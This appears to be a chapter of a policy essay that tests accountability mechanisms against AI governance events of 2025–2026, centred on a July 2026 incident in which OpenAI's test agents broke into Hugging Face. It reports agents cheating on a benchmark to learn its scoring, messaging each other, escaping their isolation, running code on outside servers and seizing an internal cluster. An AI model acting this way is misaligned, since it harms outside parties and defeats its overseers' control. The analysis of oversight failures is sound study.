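The public can understand a school grade more easily than an evaluator's technical report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades leading companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies, for example, how long outside evaluators had uninterrupted access to a model before its release, and whether those evaluators could publish without the company's approval. A panel of independent experts then assigns the grades.

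In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators in six areas, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The panel gave xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The index gives journalists and policymakers a simple comparison, and it gives companies that would otherwise publish little a reason to answer the questionnaire. But a low grade costs a company money only if its customers or investors care about it. The standard is also disputable, because the index rewards companies for publishing their own safety policies, which is more common in the United States than in China, where the state sets more of the rules. And a company can improve its grade by writing a better policy document, even if its engineers don't follow it.

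Employees know more about their companies than graders do. In 2026 employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted it to be possible to pace that progress. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

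Those endorsements suggest both the letter's influence and how little it threatened either company. The signatories judged a race among all the developers, so no single firm had to answer for anything. They also attached no penalty, unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023. Individual employees have made more pointed criticisms. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and remained at the company, said that it did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

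The UN has created a more official source of public judgments, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it warned that stopping that incident did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable systems. OpenAI could more easily dismiss such a warning as self-interested if it came from a competitor. But the panel cannot compel a company to give it evidence or change its conduct, and the United States, the government with the most power over OpenAI, voted against appointing its members.

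### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had more reputation at stake than most AI developers because it had presented itself as more careful than its competitors. Grant and Keohane noticed that news companies are in a similar position. After two senior editors of *The New York Times* resigned in 2003, a commentator remarked that any company must sell the credibility of its product, but that a media company has nothing else to sell. Anthropic also sells software, but many people trusted its software because they trusted the company.

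Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

In Just Security, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" the policy's central safeguard, and cited the change as evidence that companies enforce their own rules only when it is convenient. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was more sympathetic but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic's chief scientist answered that it no longer made sense to make unilateral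 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The answer has some merit. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, people outside may be no safer, and the careful developer loses its influence over the rest. But Anthropic could have foreseen the competition in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it would bind the company even when keeping it meant falling behind. A company that drops a promise because of competition gives the public grounds to doubt its other promises.

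Anthropic does not seem to have lost much by dropping its pledge. The new policy took effect the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, and within three days it had refused him and won wide admiration. Claude's American audience grew quickly in March, and investors bought the company's shares eagerly in November. Perhaps Anthropic would have gained even more if it had kept the pledge, but nobody can separate the effect of dropping it from the effect of refusing Hegseth. Most people who switched to Claude that spring had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

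Anthropic's peers did not punish it either. OpenAI could not credibly object, because in April 2025 it had reserved the right to adjust its own safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. METR continued to review Anthropic's reports. The change may have reduced Anthropic's credibility with specialists. That would help explain why it gave METR such generous terms in October, since a company that has revised its own promise gains more from outside review.

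### Governments without an agreed standard

Peer and reputational accountability are the only external kinds that regularly apply to very powerful states, but they did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. The US government argued that earlier Security Council resolutions already allowed it to use force, while France, Germany and Russia denied this. Because governments disagreed about the standard, American officials could treat the criticism as a difference of opinion instead of a judgment that they had broken a rule. Most Americans supported the war when it began, so foreign criticism did their leaders little harm at home.

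The Security Council had not authorized NATO's 1999 war against Serbia, and an independent commission called the war technically illegal. But the commission also judged it legitimate, because it was meant to protect civilians in Kosovo and many governments accepted that purpose. NATO's members lost less standing than the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003, also without the Council's explicit approval.

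Governments have had the same trouble judging one another's use of AI. In Xinjiang, Chinese police used a computer system that combined camera footage, checkpoint records and other personal data to flag people, most of them Uyghurs, for investigation. A group of 22 states wrote to the president of the UN Human Rights Council in July 2019 to criticize China's treatment of Uyghurs. Within days, 37 others wrote to defend China and praise its campaign against terrorism. In October 2022 the Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on the region. The critics were applying human rights norms, but China could point to a larger group of peers that approved of its conduct.

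A shared standard for governments' AI may not come soon. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. If an army's AI system killed civilians, other states could invoke the laws of war, which nearly all governments accept. If a government merely built a very powerful system in secret or deployed one after little testing, other states would have far fewer agreed rules to invoke, and they would also have to find out about it.

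Allies can still make a powerful state uncomfortable by refusing to share intelligence or to join an operation, as India did over Iraq. If they refuse only to get better terms, though, they are bargaining rather than holding the state to account.

### International bodies and their good name

International bodies depend on their reputation because most have few other ways to get governments to listen. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway. When no such programme was found, the agency's standing rose, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei in 2005. If its inspectors had been wrong, governments would have had a reason to ignore its next report.

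A joint AI laboratory would need the same kind of trust from its members, from the researchers it hoped to recruit and from governments that had not joined. People in non-member states would have no seat on its board and might have no court to go to, so criticism could be the only accountability mechanism left to them. Journalists and scientists could take up their complaints, and a laboratory that depended on public money would find it hard to ignore them. The World Bank talks to its NGO critics and defends its policies on its website for much the same reason.

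Fear of criticism can also make an institution too cautious. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank, after criticism of its dams, to avoid large dams even where they would help poor people. An AI laboratory that had been through a scandal might likewise refuse to release a medical system that would save lives, since the public would notice harm from a release more readily than deaths the system could have prevented. Fear of criticism would also give the laboratory's director a motive to hide accidents.

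The founders could reduce that motive by admitting independent evaluators and giving them the right to publish, as Anthropic did with METR. The charter would have to guarantee that right, or the director could withdraw it after an embarrassing report. Evaluation would be harder if the laboratory had a monopoly, because evaluators could not compare its models with anyone else's and no competing developer could test them, as Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's.

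## Elections and bargaining limits, which the seven leave out

Grant and Keohane's list does not include elections, the most familiar way to hold the powerful to account in a democracy. An earlier paper, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane 2003), named eight mechanisms, including elections. The 2005 article dropped electoral accountability and kept the other seven, but narrowed one of them. That mechanism had covered accountability to the colleagues, clients and professional peers who take part in a decision, and the 2005 version covers only accountability among peer organizations.

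Keohane had identified the eight mechanisms by looking at contemporary democracies. He then applied them to the UN Security Council and concluded that three hardly mattered there, because no court reviews the Council's decisions, financial markets have little influence over it, and no voters elect its members. The 2005 list contains only mechanisms already at work in world politics, so it leaves out elections.

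A global election would need a global electorate, and no law defines one. Letting states vote instead would not help. Keohane points out that equal votes for China and Cameroon would violate the equality of individuals, since China has about 50 times as many people. The main exception is the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly. It can dismiss the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act.

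The omission therefore makes sense for the World Bank, and it would for a joint AI laboratory. It makes less sense for a democratic government with its own AI, because citizens can remove that government. Grant and Keohane partly rely on voters' ability to do so when they conclude that multilateral organizations and democratic states are the only power-wielders that consistently face both delegated and participatory accountability. Powerful states face only peer and reputational accountability from outside, and both are participatory, so the delegated kind must come from inside the state, from its legislature, courts and voters.

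An election fits Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability fairly well. Voters have an undisputed right to judge a government and can impose a severe penalty. The standard is looser than a court's, because each voter may apply a different one. Voters also know only what the government, its opponents and the press have made public. Keohane cites research suggesting that voters punish governments for past performance much less than people usually assume.

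### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

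In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. About nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living major factors, according to CBS News' overview of the poll (2026).

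People may vote against a data centre for reasons other than AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed having a data centre built in their community. When asked to explain, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology, but this is a correlation, and many opponents may have had other reasons to vote as they did.

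Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. In these votes they set rules for the future rather than judging anyone's past conduct.

The race for governor of Texas came closer to electoral accountability. In 2025 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the pause existed "in name only", and she won. The coming election led Abbott to change his policy and gave his critics a good reason to check whether he had kept his word. But data centres cannot have been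 the only reason for his defeat, since Republicans lost across the country.

### What voters could not judge

Voters can see data centres, but some federal decisions about AI became public only after the election. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Four days after the election, according to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported that some of the approved companies had ties to suppliers of China's military. Licensing records released by a House committee chairman on 19 November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by that date, but voters still didn't know the scale of the approvals when they went to the polls almost six months later.

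A secret weapon or surveillance system could stay hidden for much longer. Even well-informed voters have only one vote for each office, so someone who liked Trump's economic policy but disliked his chip policy could not reward one and punish the other. Trump was not on the ballot, and the Constitution bars him from being elected president again, so any penalty for his decisions fell on other Republicans.

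Some people affected by American AI cannot vote in American elections. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australians whose records were at risk had no say in choosing the Congress that could regulate OpenAI. Grant and Keohane warn that relying on domestic elections could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic. A ban at home can also shift a burden abroad, because a company that cannot build a data centre in Ohio may build it in a country where local residents have less influence.

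### What the new Congress can do

The election will probably affect what Congress can learn about AI sooner than it affects the law. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the power to subpoena, which lets a committee compel testimony and documents, passes to the Democrats on 3 January 2027. On 24 November four senior House Democrats asked Trump about the White House's communications with Nvidia's board and what he had known about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. National Law Review reports that House Democrats have also asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Recipients could ignore such letters in November, but from January committees can follow up with subpoenas. Officials may still resist for some time, because the Justice Department, which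 answers to Trump, decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress.

Changing the law or removing a president takes many more votes.

| Action | Votes needed | Democrats' position in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a subpoena | Majority of a committee | Enough |
| Pass most bills in the Senate | 60 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to block a bill | 4 short |
| Override a presidential veto | Two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote | At most 31 short in the House, 11 short in the Senate |
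| Impeach and remove a president | House majority, then two thirds of the Senate | Enough in the House, 11 short in the Senate |

Trump has opposed binding safety rules for AI and keeps his veto until January 2029. Democrats also disagree with each other. Some want to license AI developers, some want to give them a federal charter like a bank's, and others want a government agency to write safety standards. National Law Review expects that many proposals will not become law before the 2028 election cycle. AI rules might pass as part of a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which are harder for a president to veto. Republicans may also become more willing to compromise, since 66 percent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI.

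### A state without competitive elections

China's government never faces a vote that it could lose. In March 2023 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, elected Xi Jinping to a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. Keohane gives Stalin as an example of accountability in name only, because he was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but a member who demanded an account from him "would have had a short life expectancy".

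Chinese officials do answer to their superiors, even for abuses of technology. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes on more than 1,300 bank depositors' phones red to keep them from protesting about frozen deposits. A red code marked a person as a covid risk and restricted their movement. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. But nobody could vote out the leaders who had built a system that gave officials this much control over people's movements.

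The Chinese government also responds to public anger. It dropped most of its covid restrictions within weeks of street protests in November 2022. Police detained some of the protesters, however, so the public had influence without any recognized right to judge its leaders. An Indonesian cannot vote in China or the United States, but she is more likely to find out what the American government has done to Indonesians than what the Chinese government has done to them, because an opposition party and a free press in the United States gain from exposing it.

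### A bargain between rivals

Other governments can still limit a powerful state when it needs something from them. Grant and Keohane think such negotiation constraints limit relatively powerful states more than accountability does, but that the more powerful the state, the less these constraints restrict it on any single issue.

The United States and China are bargaining over AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they settled on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next round was due by November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence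 (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government's statement says "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Neither the United States nor China has said which AI incidents would justify using their agreed communication channel or what they would have to tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that shuts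 down a hospital.

The AI talks are one item in a larger package. The same summit produced a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two sides are still working on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### Who depends on whose chips

Almost every organization that holds advanced AI depends on foreign chips or foreign chipmaking equipment. American companies design most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. China wants these chips and dominates the supply of several minerals that the electronics industry needs, so China and the United States can each hurt the other by restricting exports.

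Bargaining between the United States and China restrained both governments in November. Trump put off tougher limits on chip exports before he met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, according to US media reports cited in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He told reporters that nobody would want "to insult China just before you get there". In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, an economist argues that China had reason not to reimpose controls on rare earths because doing so would destroy the trade truce.

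The restraint was partial. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres there. Exporters now need a licence unless they are shipping to US-headquartered companies. China threatened countermeasures. The five countries had done nothing to the United States, but the rule makes it harder for their companies to buy chips. They also have much less to bargain with than China has.

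A bargain differs from a judgment because either side can settle it with something unrelated. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". If China bought more soybeans and the United States relaxed its chip rules in return, no AI system in either country would be safer, and no one would have decided whether a Chinese developer had been careless. Export controls determine who may have the chips but do not require the buyer to test its models or report an escaped agent.

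### When a treaty would create accountability

A treaty could give the American and Chinese governments obligations to each other before any dispute arises. For example, each could promise to report within 24 hours any break-in by its companies' AI agents in the other's territory, and to let technical staff from both sides examine the logs. If the United States then concealed a break-in at a Chinese hospital, China could cite the broken promise and impose a penalty that both had accepted in advance. Its complaint would remain valid even if the United States offered a trade concession, such as cheaper soybeans.

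Some commitments already set a standard but include no way to check compliance. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If either country broke that commitment, the other could accuse it of violating a standard both had accepted. But the agreement includes no inspections, so the other government might never find out.

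A treaty that allows inspections may still not settle who decides whether a party has broken it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and neither the commission that handled such disputes nor anyone else had the authority to settle the question. The United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI treaty would need an agreed procedure for deciding whether a party has broken it, like the one the WTO's members created for trade.

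Such a treaty looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thought September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries can manage now, though he expected dialogue to help each understand the risks.

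### Approval before release

Governments can also require a developer to get permission before it releases a model. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes independent audits before release. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Under a full approval system, a developer would submit its test results to an agency, whose experts might repeat some of the tests, and the developer could not release the model until the agency agreed.

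A sign-off of this kind is a check, not accountability. A refusal doesn't imply wrongdoing by the developer, and careful and careless developers alike must wait for approval.

Checks are especially useful where a mistake is hard to reverse. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a fine might deter other companies, but no court can retrieve all the copies.

Approval can also weaken accountability later. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient injured by a burst catheter could not sue its manufacturer under state law over its safety, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale. A year later the court let a patient sue over a drug's warnings, although the same agency had approved the label. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by stating in an AI law that approval is no defence against a lawsuit.

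An approval is also only as reliable as the agency's knowledge of the product. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI agency would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the people who understand a new model best usually work for its developer. If the government had built the model, the agency would also need independence from the president, who could otherwise order it to approve the release.

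A requirement that applied only at release would miss harm that models do during testing, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Preventing that harm would require developers to get approval earlier, before training a model or giving its agents any access to the internet.

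## One incident put to all seven: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents exercises in exploiting software flaws from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some exercises had no known solution, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, got online, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

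Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but OpenAI had built the agents, chosen the exercises and switched off some safeguards for the test, so it had to answer for what the agents did. By early December, all seven mechanisms had had more than four months to work.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data was safe. Most of the table's dates up to late July come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

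| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, repairs it and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
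| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model mainly responsible and its relatives |
| 29 July–16 August | Investigators from METR and Redwood visit OpenAI three times |
| 10 August | 51 House Democrats write to OpenAI or Anthropic |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
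| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| 9 September | Members of a Senate subcommittee write to Sam Altman |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes its brief |
| 30 September | The Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

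### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's hierarchy had the information it needed weeks before the breach, but the information did not reach the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. They did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

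After 20 July, teams from across OpenAI reported regularly to its executives. The company judged that the incident "should never have occurred" and set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious kind of alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These changes corrected a procedure, and there is no report that OpenAI dismissed, demoted or disciplined anyone over the breach. Several senior people left that summer, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and of safety systems among them. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left without a public announcement. Nothing suggests these departures were penalties.

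OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed its models' most dangerous abilities, days after admitting its part in the breach, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the team was already gone when OpenAI began to hold back in August, and that OpenAI has not said who made that decision. No public evidence shows that the breach affected the careers of those who let the tests continue.

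### Supervisors and funders

The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, received regular briefings from July on, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026). Neither the committee nor the OpenAI Foundation is known to have criticized the executives or ordered anything.

Members of Congress did not appoint OpenAI's managers and cannot remove them, so they are supervisors only in a loose sense. They can demand information and change the law. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led a letter to OpenAI that had 29 signatures, and a letter to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three other companies, had 22 (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The signatories asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its safety controls, and they called for hearings. They were in the minority, so they could not compel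 a reply.

The Senate inquiry had more authority. The letters to Altman came from members of a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. He thought it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties sent questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

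At the hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and Chris Painter of METR asked for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the senators did not agree on any next steps. No reply from OpenAI to the 16 questions appears to be public. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so a Democrat will decide whether to pursue the answers.

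The European Commission had also done no more than ask questions, and EU rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

No funder is known to have acted over the breach. OpenAI is funded by sales and investment, and no government agency is reported to have suspended a contract or made payment conditional on an explanation. The only known payment connected with the investigation was in kind and came from OpenAI. METR refused a fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about 400,000 dollars, to analyse the agents' records.

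### Courts, customers and investors

The lawsuits came after the letters from Congress, but the claimants asked for real penalties. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes two of the suits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, accused OpenAI of breaking California's laws on computer fraud and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman. He asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, which would make a lawsuit about past conduct a check on future training. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating.

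California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company for public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these incidents were necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, investigators with legal powers got a fuller count than the public did.

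Bonta wants an injunction and up to 2,500 dollars from each defendant for every violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be 400,000 dollars, about the value of METR's free credits. The total would be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI's statements misled. An injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI, because it could limit how the company tests its models. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

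Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, is not known to have sued. It reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models and helped with Hugging Face's account of the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating. A company that works with OpenAI has reasons to settle its complaints quietly, which leaves attorneys general and campaign groups to go to court.

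Customers seem not to have reacted. No boycott or fall in sales has been traced to the breach, and OpenAI reported that it did not affect how its products worked or whether they were available. The agents did not touch customers' data, so subscribers lost nothing. Investors' opinion is harder to judge because OpenAI is private and has no daily share price, but Calcalist reported that the company kept preparing for a share sale that could value it at a trillion dollars.

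### Investigators, competitors and the public

METR and Redwood produced the most detailed outside account. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, and received more than a thousand complete records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions raised by their first draft, then gave them a broader set of records after their second draft described gaps in the evidence. OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

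OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and excluded its own response and its plans to prevent another breach. It could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, although the investigators wrote that, apart from cases they flagged, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. As a result of these limits, the report contains detailed judgements of the agents' behaviour but hardly any of OpenAI's managers.

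The investigators also said they wanted to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates air crashes. METR has since set out what a full investigation would need, including interviews with staff and the ability to study training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

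Other people in the industry asked for more information within days. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, as saying that OpenAI should share "far more details". Delangue called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three break-ins, and later a fourth, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

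The UN panel gave the most official public judgment in its brief of 21 September. Besides warning about keeping control of more capable systems, it found that engineers had noticed unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. The brief could damage OpenAI's reputation among governments, but no known survey has measured how the breach affected the company's standing.

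| Mechanism | Information | Judgment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Warnings from May did not reach the right leaders; regular reports to executives from July | OpenAI's admission on 26 August that it should have responded earlier | None known |
| Supervisory | Committee briefings from July; questions from Congress in August and September and from the Commission in November | Hawley's criticism in September; no formal finding | None known |
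| Fiscal | None found | None found | None found |
| Legal | Complaint of 16 November, with an alleged total of more than 80 incidents | None yet | None yet; California and Florida want injunctions |
| Market | None found | None found | None found |
| Peer | METR and Redwood's report on 26 August | Detailed on the agents, slight on the managers | None known |
| Public reputational | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and later press reports | UN panel's brief on 21 September | Some loss of standing, which nobody has measured |

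### The two-week pause

The most serious known consequence for OpenAI was the delay to its own research. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI attributed the delay to both the breach and evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. New monitoring raised computing costs by about 20 percent for the work it covered, and OpenAI moved staff to security and safety.

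Nobody outside OpenAI imposed any of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay to Astra. No regulator set the length of the pause or could have objected when it ended, so it was self-restraint by Grant and Keohane's definition.

OpenAI could still have paused because it expected a penalty otherwise, in which case accountability would have worked without anyone using it. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, which suggests that it began by 4 August, before the House Democrats wrote and more than a month before the Senate did. The letters may have influenced what OpenAI published, but they probably did not cause the pause.

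Other penalties were already possible in early August. The Commission had just gained the power to fine, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce OpenAI's safety commitments, and buyers of its shares would want to know whether it could control its models. Employees could also leave, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have done so if there had been no pause. If OpenAI acted to keep them, that was mostly a negotiation constraint, because it needed their work.

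Another, simpler explanation is that continuing as before would have endangered OpenAI's own systems, since agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. No document or testimony yet shows whether executives also feared a penalty, though the lawsuits might produce such evidence.

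### Pressure from outside or the company's own choice

On one reading, several weak mechanisms together changed OpenAI's conduct. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed the tests two days later. After 20 July, when an outside company had been harmed and the public knew, it shut down a whole family of models and delayed its most important training. The second compromise of its network was more serious, so a stricter response was likely in any case. But after calls for disclosure, OpenAI also steadily released information it had not given at first, and the investigators' drafts directly led it to supply more records.

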